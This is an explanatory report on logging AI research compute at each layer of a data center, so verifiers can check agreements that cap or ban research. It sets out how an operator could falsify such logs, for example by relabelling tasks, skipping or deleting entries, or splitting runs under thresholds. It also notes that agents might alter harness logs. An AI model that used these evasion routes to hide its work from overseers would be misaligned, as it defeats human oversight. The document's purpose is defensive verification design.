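# Choosing where in the data-center stack to log AI research activity

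## The layers of an AI data center and who controls them

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of servers that carry accelerators, the chips that do the heavy computation of AI. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies use them to train models, test them and serve customers, and researchers use them to try out ideas for the next generation of models. A workload is any piece of computing that runs on the chips, such as a training run, an evaluation or a batch of calls to a finished model. A request for a workload passes through several layers of software, which engineers call the stack, before it reaches the chip that runs it. Almost every layer can keep a log, a running record of what passes through it.

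Cloud companies already keep usage logs for billing, service tuning and fraud detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists their typical contents: hardware configuration, chip-hours used, accelerator type, network layout, power draw and bandwidth. A newer idea is to use logs to give outsiders evidence that a company or country is keeping a promise to restrict or slow AI research. Logs used this way must withstand tampering, because the party that keeps them may have a reason to falsify them.

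### Why outsiders want a record

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories, who numbered 1,224 by the next day, write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, but they do not call on anyone to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. According to experts cited in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the labs are appealing to government because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground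 to less cautious rivals, so they want a neutral party that can verify that a slowdown is happening and hold everyone to the same rules.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from that draft and examines how anyone could check compliance with its limits on research. It defines restricted research as research that an agreement prohibits, for instance because it contributes to AI capabilities or because it threatens the verification system, as work on decentralized training methods might. Proposals differ in how much they would forbid, and the paper leaves open which research to prohibit. It points out that researchers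 need compute to test their ideas, so records of data-center activity can provide evidence about research, though they don't capture ideas that are never tested on a data center's computers.

A milder proposal would keep the research legal but reduce its share of the chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company record every workload in a database, with the GPU-hours used, the chip type, the time window and, depending on the kind of work, the owner, model, code and datasets. One example row shows a research job by the user "mchen" that used 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to run train.py on the dataset web-mix-v9. The company would then sort the rows into work that advances AI capabilities and work that does not, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen do not think the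 basic version could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under heavy pressure to cheat. They argue that additional measures could keep the error at around 6%.

Existing rules require less than either proposal. Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order, and Britain's voluntary arrangement with developers, and found that all three relied on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations science brief, argues that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight and suggests remedies that include audit trails that are hard to falsify.

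The operator runs the monitored data center or its software and might want to falsify the record. The verifier checks the operator's claims, and could be an auditor the company pays, a regulator, a rival state or an international body with staff from several signatory countries. How hard the operator will try to deceive the verifier, and with what resources, varies greatly across these cases.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into two tasks. The first is to check that the operator's declarations of compute use are truthful and that the declared uses comply with the rules. The second is to check that there are no undeclared uses, whether in data centers the verifier knows about or in hidden ones. A log kept inside a known data center can help with both tasks, except for finding hidden data centers, which relies on intelligence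 agencies, whistleblowers and similar sources.

How much technology the verifier needs depends on the claim. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives some examples: that certain chips run only finished models and train none, that the model a company uses for its own research has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, also starts by turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and stresses that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concluded that existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would require major investment in new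 infrastructure.

### From a request to the chip

A research agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own with tools such as a code editor. Suppose an agent has to find out whether a new way of filtering training data produces a better small model.

The task enters at the orchestration layer, the software that gives AI agents their tasks, tools and memory and passes messages between them. The AI developer's engineers normally write and administer it. A human researcher who works without agents skips this layer and submits the experiment directly.

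From here the work takes two routes. The agent must call a trained model repeatedly to plan the test and write the code, then start a training run to carry out the test.

Calls to a trained model pass through the inference gateway before they reach the accelerators. The gateway typically checks the caller's key, chooses a server that holds the right model and counts the tokens, the word fragments in which companies measure text. The developer's engineers administer the gateway, unless the developer buys access to another company's model, in which case that company does. *ETCInfer* (2026), a paper on saving energy while models answer requests, describes a working system that uses KServe as the gateway and vLLM to run the model behind it. The part of KServe that routes requests was modified to read the performance target sent with each one, so a gateway's administrator can change which details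 of a request the software reads.

The training run goes to the job scheduler, the software that decides which workload runs on which accelerators, and when. The developer's cluster team usually administers the scheduler, although a cloud company may do so for a customer who rents a ready-made cluster. *ETCInfer* used Kubernetes, a common program for managing clusters, at this layer.

An organization that owns its machines may not administer all the software that manages them. *Cascadia* (2026), a paper that presents a competing design, compares commercial AI platforms from IBM, Nutanix, VMware and HPE. On all four, the control plane (the programs that manage the rest of the system) must be working before a model can produce its first token. HPE hosts part of that management in its own cloud even when the servers are on the customer's premises, except in a version it sells for sites with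 no outside connection.

Both routes end at a server. A typical server at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States, described in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), has two 64-core processors, four Nvidia H100 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, between 384 gigabytes and 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory, and local storage. Fast internal links connect these parts. The small model in the example might fit on one such machine, whereas the large-scale activity that Baker and colleagues want to oversee occupies thousands of accelerators for months.

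On many rented servers, a hypervisor sits between the hardware and the customer's programs, where it divides the physical server into virtual machines and controls them. The cloud provider administers the hypervisor and the customer administers what runs inside the virtual machines, so control of a rented data center is divided between two companies. A bare server has no hypervisor. One operating system runs directly on the hardware, and whoever administers it, often the AI developer, controls the machine's main software.

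Administrators can also split a single accelerator among several virtual machines or users. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), this makes oversight harder because virtualization hides low-level telemetry (the readings a machine reports about itself), so an observer can no longer attribute the chip's use to a particular party.

The bottom layer is the accelerator, which executes kernels, short programs for operations such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Its firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip and manages its power and memory, comes from the manufacturer, but the server's administrator normally installs the updates and decides which programs may read the chip's telemetry. Ansari reports that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, data traffic and power. However, software can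 reach these counters through firmware interfaces, and Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. The *ETCInfer* team collected each chip's power, temperature and utilization with an Nvidia monitoring tool, and changed the chips' clock frequency through a related Nvidia interface. The same administrator could therefore read the telemetry and alter the behavior that produced it.

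### The devices beside the path

Some equipment in the data center works outside the server's main processor and operating system, and could keep a record of its own.

The management controller (baseboard management controller, or BMC) is a small separate computer on the server's board that can monitor and restart the server without relying on the server's operating system. The data center's hardware staff normally administer it over the network. For example, the emulated controller in *Cnuas* (2026), a software emulation of a rack of AI servers, boots its own Linux system and runs OpenBMC, an open-source program for such devices. It publishes sensor readings and a hardware inventory, switches the server's power on and off, and gives staff a remote console. None of these functions involves reading a researcher's files or an agent's instructions.

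A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card that has its own processors and operating system and carries a server's traffic. In a rented server, the cloud provider usually administers the DPU and can use it to enforce network rules that the customer cannot turn off. In a developer's own data center, the developer's infrastructure staff administer it.

Network cables connect the servers to one another and to storage. During a large training run, they carry intermediate results between accelerators on different servers. The operator's network staff administer the switches at the ends, but the cables themselves have no software. A verifier could ask to attach a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cable. Baker and colleagues envisage taps that both sides have vetted, whose recordings the verifier would compare with the workloads the operator declared.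 Amodo is building a pilot along these lines on a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators.

### Hashes, commitments and attestation

Wherever the log originates, the verifier needs some assurance that nobody rewrote it afterwards and that the agreed software produced it. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article by Dong from Tsinghua University, describes tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what actions it took, which parties other than the developer could also hold. Such schemes rely on a few standard cryptographic techniques.

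A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a very different one. No one has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A commitment uses a hash to fix a record without revealing it. The operator takes the record *m*, adds a long random number *r*, computes the hash *c* = H(*r*, *m*) and gives *c* to the verifier the same day. If a dispute arises months later, the operator hands over *r* and *m*, and the verifier recomputes the hash and checks that it matches *c*. Without the random number, the verifier could discover the record early by hashing likely ones ("no training runs tonight") until one matched. A commitment prevents the operator from changing the record later, but it doesn't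 show that the record was true when the operator made it.

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. In a common design, the manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip at the factory. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software as it loads. The chip later signs those hashes together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so the operator can't present an old statement as new. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell hardware with attestation features. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and trust that the key is still secret. It learns which program was loaded, but not what the operator used it for.

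### A working hypothesis

As a rule of thumb, logs from higher layers of the stack contain more information about what an experiment was but are easier for the operator to falsify.

In the example, the orchestration layer records the agent's assignment in plain words, including that it concerned filtering training data. The job scheduler records a job name, an owner and a number of accelerators. The chip records a count of multiplications, which could belong to many different experiments. Computer scientists call this difference between a low-level observation and the meaning of the activity the semantic gap. The developer appears to have more control over the layers that record more detail. Its engineers wrote the orchestration software and can rewrite its log in an afternoon, whereas the manufacturer signs the chip's firmware, and the verifier could own a tap on a cable. If the hypothesized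 trade-off between detail and security holds throughout the stack, a verifier must either give up security to gain detail or combine records from several layers. If it fails at some layer, that layer may offer more or less of both than its position suggests.

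## Working out which facts a rule needs and where those facts exist

How much detail a verifier must collect depends on the rule. If the rule limits the size of a company's training runs, an inspector needs the size of each run and can ignore the agents' instructions. If the rule forbids research on a topic, the instructions could be enough to show whether anyone is breaking it, and the size of a run is nearly irrelevant.

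One way to turn a rule into record fields is to imagine two workloads, one the rule allows and one it forbids, and write down every difference between them that matters under the rule. Each difference is a fact the record has to contain. The next step is to find the lowest layer at which each fact exists. A fact exists at a layer if changing the fact would have to change something the layer handles. For example, a customer and a company researcher might put the same question to the same model. The accelerator would do the same arithmetic for both, so no log on the accelerator could separate the two requests, however detailed or secure it was.

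### One experiment, recorded at every layer

Suppose a team of AI agents at an AI company tests a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights (the numbers it learns) after each batch of training data. A better optimizer reaches the same quality with less computation. The agents train the same small language model twice, once with AdamW, a standard optimizer, and once with their own, and compare the results. The two runs together occupy 64 H100 GPUs in eight servers for six hours, or 384 GPU-hours.

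An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format that training usually uses. If the runs achieve 40% of that speed, which is plausible, they perform 64 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 21,600 ≈ 5.5 × 10^20 operations in the six hours. The table shows what an ordinary, unaltered log at each layer would probably contain.

| Layer or device | Likely record of the experiment | What the record lacks |
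|---|---|---|
| Orchestration layer | The task in words, the agents' messages, their code edits and their conclusion | Proof that the chips ran the code the agents discussed |
| Inference gateway | The agents' calls to a trained model: key, model name, time, token counts, perhaps the text | The two training runs, which take another route |
| Job scheduler | Two jobs with an owner, a script name, 64 GPUs, and start and end times | What the script did, and whether the GPUs were busy |
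| Hypervisor, if there is one | Eight virtual machines with eight GPUs each, and their memory and disk activity | The names of programs and files, unless someone reconstructs them |
| Accelerator | Power, temperature, memory use and activity counts for each of 64 chips | Who ordered the work, and why |
| Management controller | Power draw, temperatures and restarts for each of eight servers | Nearly everything about the software |
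| Data processing unit | Times, volumes and addresses of network traffic | Work that stays inside one server |
| Network tap | A copy or fingerprint of the data on one cable | Work that stays inside one server, and the meaning of the data |

The purpose of the experiment may also be recorded outside the orchestration layer. The gateway has this information if it stores the text of the agents' calls, and a carelessly chosen script name could reveal it at the scheduler.

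The optimizer does exist at lower layers of the stack. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight in the model, so an optimizer that keeps only one uses less of the accelerator's memory and executes different instructions. A specialist with a complete trace of those instructions could probably work out the new method. Ordinary telemetry often records only a few averaged readings a second, which could easily hide the difference. A fact can therefore exist at a layer even if the telemetry collected there doesn't reveal it.

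### The semantic gap

Researchers working on virtual machines were calling this problem the semantic gap by 2001. They wanted to move security services, including logging, out of the operating system and into the hypervisor below it. An intruder who takes over an operating system can switch off its log, but cannot reach a log the hypervisor keeps. But a hypervisor handles memory pages and disk blocks, while the people who read the log want to know about users, programs and files.

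Two years later, Garfinkel and Rosenblum described the same dilemma for intrusion detectors in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*. Running a detector inside the monitored machine gives it an excellent view but makes it easy to attack, while moving it to the network makes it harder to attack but gives it a poor view. They put their detector in the hypervisor, built a prototype called Livewire and used it to detect real attacks. They called the method virtual machine introspection, a name that is still used.

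A programmer inside the operating system can call a ready-made function to identify a running program. Introspection takes more work because a developer at the hypervisor has only the raw memory and must rebuild the operating system's structures from it, as *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) explains. To list the running programs, a typical tool first finds the address of the first entry in the operating system's program list. It then reads the name at a known distance from the start of the entry, reads the address of the next entry at another known distance, and repeats this until the list ends. The addresses differ from machine to machine, and the distances can change with each version of the operating system.

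*RealmEye* (2026), a paper on introspection for a newer kind of protected virtual machine, calls the semantic gap the field's central challenge and recounts two decades of attempts to narrow it. One tool, Virtuoso, partly automated the writing of the reconstruction programs. Another, VMwatcher, compared the views from inside and outside the virtual machine, because a program that appears in only one view is probably hiding.

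The reconstruction often relies on data structures that the monitored party can alter. An intruder who controls the operating system can remove a program from the program list, and the program will keep running if the operating system allocates processor time from a different list. A tool that follows the first list will miss it. A more thorough intruder could change the operating system to store the real names elsewhere and leave innocent ones in the usual place. Security researchers therefore distinguish a weak semantic gap, where the operating system keeps to its normal layout and closing the gap is an engineering problem, from a strong one, where the operating system itself may be hostile and the gap is much harder to close.

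Verification of AI research resembles the strong version but is worse in one respect. In the usual intrusion case, the monitor's owner also chose the operating system and knows what it looked like before the break-in. In an AI data center, the operator is the party under suspicion and has controlled the software from the first day. A verifier who searched accelerator memory for AdamW's two running averages would be relying on the memory layout of the operator's training software, which an engineer could change. Classifiers that guess the type of workload from power draw have a similar weakness, since they learn patterns from ordinary software. *RealmEye* adds that traditional introspection presupposes a trustworthy hypervisor, which a verifier can't assume if the AI developer runs it.

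Operators can make some records with little interpretation. For example, a hypervisor can save a snapshot of a virtual machine and then log every outside input with its exact timing, which is enough to replay the machine's whole execution later. Someone must eventually understand the execution, but that can happen after it is recorded. Counts of chips and hours need even less interpretation.

According to *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026), the security policies in the classic problem use operating-system concepts. An AI agreement would create a wider gap, because terms such as "training" and "capabilities research" are further from the machine than "file" or "user".

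### Four rules and the fields they require

The table applies the method to four rules that a company or a group of countries might adopt. If a fact exists low in the stack but can only be read higher up, the table lists both places.

| Rule | Fact needed | Lowest place where the fact exists |
|---|---|---|
| No training above a threshold | Operations performed by each chip | Accelerator |
| | Whether the operations were training | Accelerator, as instructions; readable in the code on the server |
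| | Which chips and which successive jobs formed one run | Network traffic for simultaneous work; saved model files for successive jobs |
| Only approved models may run | The exact weights in use | Accelerator memory |
| | Which weights have approval | A list outside the data center |
| | The tools and instructions around the model, if approval covers them | Orchestration layer |
| A cap on the share of compute spent on capabilities research | Type and hours of every chip, busy or idle | Accelerator |
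| | All the compute the company can use | Purchase and rental records, outside any one data center |
| | The purpose of each workload | Orchestration layer, or the researchers' own plans |
| | Whether customer conversations later become training data | Stored datasets, possibly months afterwards |
| No research of a named kind | The method under test | Accelerator, as instructions; readable in the code on the server |
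| | Whether the method is new, or on the forbidden list | Comparison with known methods, outside the data center |
| | The aim of the work and what it taught the researchers | Orchestration layer if agents do the work; otherwise notes and conversations |

The training threshold depends mostly on facts from the bottom of the stack. The size of a run is the sum of the operations counted on every chip over the whole period. The hard part is deciding which jobs to add together. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, an operator could divide a run of 5 × 10^24 into ten jobs, each half the permitted size and each continuing from the weights that the previous job saved. To prevent this, each job's record needs a hash of the weights it started from and a hash of the weights it produced. The verifier can then match the end of one job to the beginning of the next and add up the chain. If a job starts from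 trained weights that match no earlier record, the operator would need to explain where they came from. The optimizer experiment would pass, because it is about 1,800 times smaller than the limit.

The second rule depends mainly on a hash of the weights that each accelerator loads, which the verifier compares with the approved list. A compressed or slightly retrained copy of an approved model would have a different hash, so the rule must state whether such copies need new approval. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the optimizer experiment, because the two small models that the agents train change at every step and can't be on the list, even if the model that the agents call is. An inspector could find this breach without learning that the experiment involved optimizers. A company that still wants to train models would need exceptions, and judging each one would again require knowing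 what the training was for.

A list of approved models also doesn't limit what those models are used for. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an agreement between rival states that includes both an approved list and a list of forbidden uses. Cankaya regards covertly running an approved model for a forbidden use as the hardest violation to defend against. A log of weight hashes would look the same whether or not this violation occurred.

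The same problem arises with a deployment lag, a rule that two forum users, elifland and romeo (2026), discuss in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. A company under a six-month lag may do AI research only with models that are at least six months old. If the lag covers only internal use, the company can still serve its newest model to customers. The verifier has to know which calls were for research as well as which model handled them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that the company's researchers might otherwise do their work through its public product or another company's.

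Cankaya expects that totals, such as the operations in a training run or the ratio of training to other use, will be too coarse to expose covert development. In the working paper, Cankaya calls for evidence that identifies every workload, down to a single pass of data through a model, so that a verifier could screen each one for violations of any rule the parties later adopt. Cankaya asks readers whether this demanding standard is too ambitious. The argument is convincing for the agreement Cankaya has in mind, which lists forbidden uses. A cap on the share of compute is a rule about totals, so small errors matter less, but the verifier still needs enough detail about individual workloads to check that the company categorized them correctly.

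### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The most developed scheme for the third rule is the workload database and audited report that Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026. Lifland calls such reports verified compute allocation disclosures, or VCAD. Like any verifier, the auditors must confirm that the compute they can inspect is divided as claimed and that the company has no other compute. Lifland argues that almost every plan to slow AI development, short of switching off the GPUs, depends on something like this, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that nobody monitors.

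In the database that Dean and Larsen describe, the fields beyond GPU-hours, chip type and time window depend on which of four types of workload a row covers:

- Research and development rows name the owner, the code and the datasets. They also contain pointers to the agent that started the job and to any workloads or agents that the job started in turn.
- External inference rows, which cover calls from customers, contain the customer's key or login, the model, the tokens and a transcript. They also state whether the conversation feeds into training.
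- Internal inference rows cover the company's own calls to its models. They contain the same fields, plus a pointer to any AI research jobs that the calls launched.
- Monitoring rows cover models that check other workloads, and they point to the workloads being checked.

The company omits the transcript where a customer has a zero-data-retention agreement, under which it promises not to store the text.

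The pointers matter for the optimizer experiment because they would let an auditor go from the training runs to the agents' calls to a trained model and read in the transcripts what the runs were for. The two runs would appear as research rows with a script, a dataset and a total of 384 GPU-hours. The calls would appear as internal inference on other chips, with additional GPU-hours. No single layer holds everything needed for these rows. The gateway has the keys and tokens, the scheduler has the owners and times, and a pointer exists only if the orchestration software attaches an identifier to each job an agent submits.

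The field on training poses a different problem. A customer conversation is a service on the day it takes place, but it becomes research material if the company trains on it two months later. Nothing at the gateway on the first day determines whether that will happen, so the company must either decide in advance whether to train on it or correct old rows.

Once the rows exist, the company converts the hours of different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the workloads using both AI and human judgment. Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute used for anything that has a positive effect on capabilities, including safety research that happens to improve them. The category covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports any of these. It therefore includes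 the optimizer experiment and the agents' calls. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two hypothetical disclosures that use invented percentages. One is for a company that is not slowing down, and the other is for the same company after it has moved compute away from capabilities research.

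| Use of compute | Without slowing | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first column adds up to 98% and the second to 99%. The remainder is customer use that the company later trains on, and including it brings the capabilities totals to 66% and 20%. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid cycle in which AI systems improve their successors) by a year. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

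The proposal depends heavily on the definition of capabilities research, which Dean and Larsen admit is hard to make precise. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set out what a definition must achieve. Limiting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies rename or adjust their work to escape the limit, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. Westover and Sheffield observe that a very simple definition, counting all of an AI company's work as capabilities work, meets every requirement.

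Under that definition, the purpose of a workload would no longer matter, and the verifier would need only an inventory of chips and the hours they ran, both of which exist at the bottom of the stack. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies free to use the remaining compute for safety research and because public access to models spreads power and information. But the narrower definition requires the verifier to collect facts about purpose from layers that the operator can more easily rewrite.

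### Research of a named kind

The fourth rule is the hardest to translate into fields, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* examines it in the most detail. The draft agreement it builds on uses "restricted research" for both controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and banned research, but the paper uses the term only for banned research. An operator doing controlled research wants to show that a declared project kept to its approved plan, and a detailed record helps it do so. Under a ban, the operator has to show that no banned research took place, which requires a complete record.

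Completeness is only possible where the verifier has access. The paper considers three types of violator: states with secret projects, well-known companies that generally obey the law, and academics or other researchers with few resources. Data-center logs mainly concern the companies. Of the paper's 28 ways to check compliance, five apply to chips that their owners have declared:

- reviewing training code for new methods
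- screening the text of model calls
- reviewing training data
- classifying chip activity
- restricting chips to approved models

According to the paper, chip activity alone probably could not settle whether research was restricted. If an agreement banned all new training, a classifier would only have to separate training from other use, but most realistic definitions would be harder to enforce this way. The paper's suggested features for a classifier include power draw, memory bandwidth and the user's organization, but a chip cannot measure the last of these. For declared organizations, the paper lists automated code review and monitoring of model calls as the best methods, and both use material from the upper layers. Many companies already screen calls for misuse, so adding AI research to the screening would be a small step, but proving to inspectors that it covers every call would be much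 harder.

AI research experiments can be very small. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two advanced models with published weights. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to add up the operations in the experiments and estimate the combined speed of the hardware. Barnett estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations under a cap of eight H100s. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites this estimate and concludes that no known method can reliably find clusters that small worldwide.

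Eight GPUs are hard to notice even in a data center that inspectors already know about. In a cluster of 100,000, they are 0.008% of the total. The optimizer experiment is eight times larger but uses only 0.064% of the cluster for six hours. It is also large by historical standards. Barnett estimates that the published experiments behind AdamW took 1.76 × 10^19 operations, which the 64 GPUs could complete in less than 12 minutes at the speed assumed above.

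Counting operations would miss some innovations. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so a short test was enough. ZeRO, which divides a model's training memory among many GPUs, is one of the nine, but its developers used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Barnett's figures could be too low or too high. They cover only published experiments, so they leave out failed attempts and early exploration, and some papers did not report their hardware. But researchers who face a limit would probably learn to manage with less. The hardware behind a typical innovation roughly doubled in speed each year, and if that trend continued to 2028, the median would be about 1,000 H100s, or 1% of the same cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that many ideas succeed in small tests and then fail at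 larger scale, so anyone who wants to use a new method in a leading model has to test it again with more compute. A log may therefore record the larger test months later even if it missed the first eight-GPU trial.

A record that is accurate enough to enforce a cap can be useless for enforcing a ban. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs provides 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks, the reporting period that Dean and Larsen suggest. Their more thorough audit would keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all GPU-hours, the error is roughly 2 million GPU-hours, enough for 5,250 experiments the size of the optimizer test. Under a cap on capabilities research, an error of this size makes the total less precise, but a large reduction would still be visible. Westover and Sheffield can reasonably treat activities that use little compute as negligible, because their aim is to limit the total. Under a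 ban on optimizer research, however, even one of those experiments would be a violation.

Random sampling wouldn't help much to catch a single experiment either. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If non-capabilities research took 4% of the cluster, as in their first example, it would use about 1.3 million GPU-hours in two weeks. If the company had filed the optimizer test under non-capabilities research as its own project, the test would have had less than a 1% chance of being among the 30. Repeated violations would be easier to catch, since the chances add up over many experiments and reports.

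To enforce a ban on a named kind of research, a verifier therefore needs a record of nearly every job, including the small ones, with enough of the code or the agents' text to show what each job was for. Negotiators could make this easier by widening the ban, for example to all training of new models on declared clusters. Most of the necessary facts would then exist at the accelerator, and the purpose of the optimizer test would no longer matter. But the wider ban would also prohibit a lot of harmless research, including much of the safety work that an agreement might be meant to protect.

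## Testing whether an operator could falsify a layer's log

An operator who breaks a research ban has a reason to falsify the log entries that would reveal it. The verifier therefore has to find out how the operator could falsify a log before relying on it. Computer security has had a standard for a related problem since 1972.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The danger was a user who wrote a program to take control of the operating system and read other people's secrets. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, presented the solution favored by a panel of specialists. It was a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

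- The mechanism must be tamperproof, since a user who can alter it can get past it.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson adds that manual alteration also counts as tampering and that the check must cover the operating system itself.

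A Honeywell computer of the time, the HIS 635, failed all three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program that wanted to read or write a file had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the check switched off. The operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyze completely, and a number of test break-ins had succeeded.

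Anderson also warned that a failed attempt to break into a system proves little about its security. If skilled attackers spend a month trying to falsify a log and fail, a state with more time might still succeed. The verifier therefore also needs a mechanism simple enough to examine.

Anderson's panel was defending a computer's owner against its users. The panel's concept left out physical security, proof of each user's identity and protection of communication lines, which Anderson expected existing measures to cover. The operator of an AI data center controls the building, employs the technicians and issues the user accounts, so a test of whether it could falsify its logs has to cover the areas the panel left out.

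### Recording instead of refusing

A reference monitor can refuse an action, but most logs only describe what happened, so a workload usually still runs if the logging software fails. The requirement that a reference monitor be "always invoked" therefore becomes, for a log, a requirement that no workload runs unrecorded and that the verifier can detect any missing record. Engineers could also make each workload wait until its record exists, but then a logging fault could halt an expensive cluster.

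Numbering the entries helps a little, because deleting one leaves a visible gap. But numbering doesn't reveal a job that was never logged, so the verifier needs a total from outside the log to check the entries against. For instance, 1,000 accelerators provide 24,000 accelerator-hours a day, and the entries for work, idle time and repairs should add up to that figure. If they add up to 22,000, the operator has to explain the missing 2,000 hours. The operator could still log a forbidden job as idle time, so the verifier also needs evidence of idleness that the operator can't easily alter.

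Financial auditors distinguish occurrence (every recorded event happened) from completeness (every event that happened is in the record). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this distinction to AI agents and proves that an audited party's own log cannot establish completeness. Applied to a data center, the proof compares two possible histories. In one, the operator ran two permitted jobs and recorded both. In the other, it ran the same two jobs plus a forbidden one, which it did not record. The two logs are identical, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. Either "violation" or "no violation" would be wrong in one of the histories, so the correct verdict is "undecidable" until the verifier has a record that the operator did not write.

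### Five points of control

Several people and programs handle a reading before it reaches the verifier. For any layer, the test is to ask who could change each of these:

- **The source**, which produces the reading. An operator who can't touch a power meter may still be able to change what it measures by running pointless calculations on idle chips.
- **The collecting software**, which determines what to read, how often, and what to leave out.
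- **The path**, meaning the cables and programs that carry the reading to storage. Someone with access to the path could drop or replace it.
- **The store**, where someone could delete or rewrite entries later.
- **The signing key**. Whoever holds it can sign a false entry that passes every check of the signature.

Each answer should list people and companies, including anyone who can install an update or open the machine's case. A point fails if the operator is on the list and the verifier would be unlikely to notice a change. One failure can be enough to let the operator falsify the log, because careful handling in later steps doesn't correct a false reading.

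Who counts as the operator depends on the agreement. In an ordinary company audit, a cloud provider might serve as an independent witness. But in the worst case Cankaya considers, a government colludes with all its domestic companies, so a cloud provider from the same country could not serve as one.

The simplest log a research agent could leave is a text file on a disk that the AI company administers. The harness, the program that runs the agent's tools and passes the results to the model, adds a line for each step. Suppose the company wants to hide the optimizer experiment, in which agents trained two small models on 64 GPUs for six hours.

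| Point | Who can change it | One way to hide the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The engineers who write the agents' instructions | Describe the task as a hardware test |
| Collecting software | The engineers who maintain the harness | Skip every line that mentions an optimizer |
| Path | The server's administrators | Send the output to a different file |
| Store | Anyone with an administrator's password | Delete the lines the next morning |
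| Signing key | The company, if there is a key at all | Sign the edited file |

The file fails at all five points, and the logs in common use share its basic weakness. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness, the software that runs the agent, wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three kept a log that the harness could only add to, but it still wrote every entry.

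The agent may also be able to alter the file. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied four widely used agents and found that all four enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming messages. An attacker who took over that code could probably bypass the permissions.

Official guidance leaves much of this to the operator. Zhao points out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but doesn't specify who should write the records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the deployer of an agent responsible for protecting the agent's logs, so a company that uses agents for its own research is responsible for protecting their logs.

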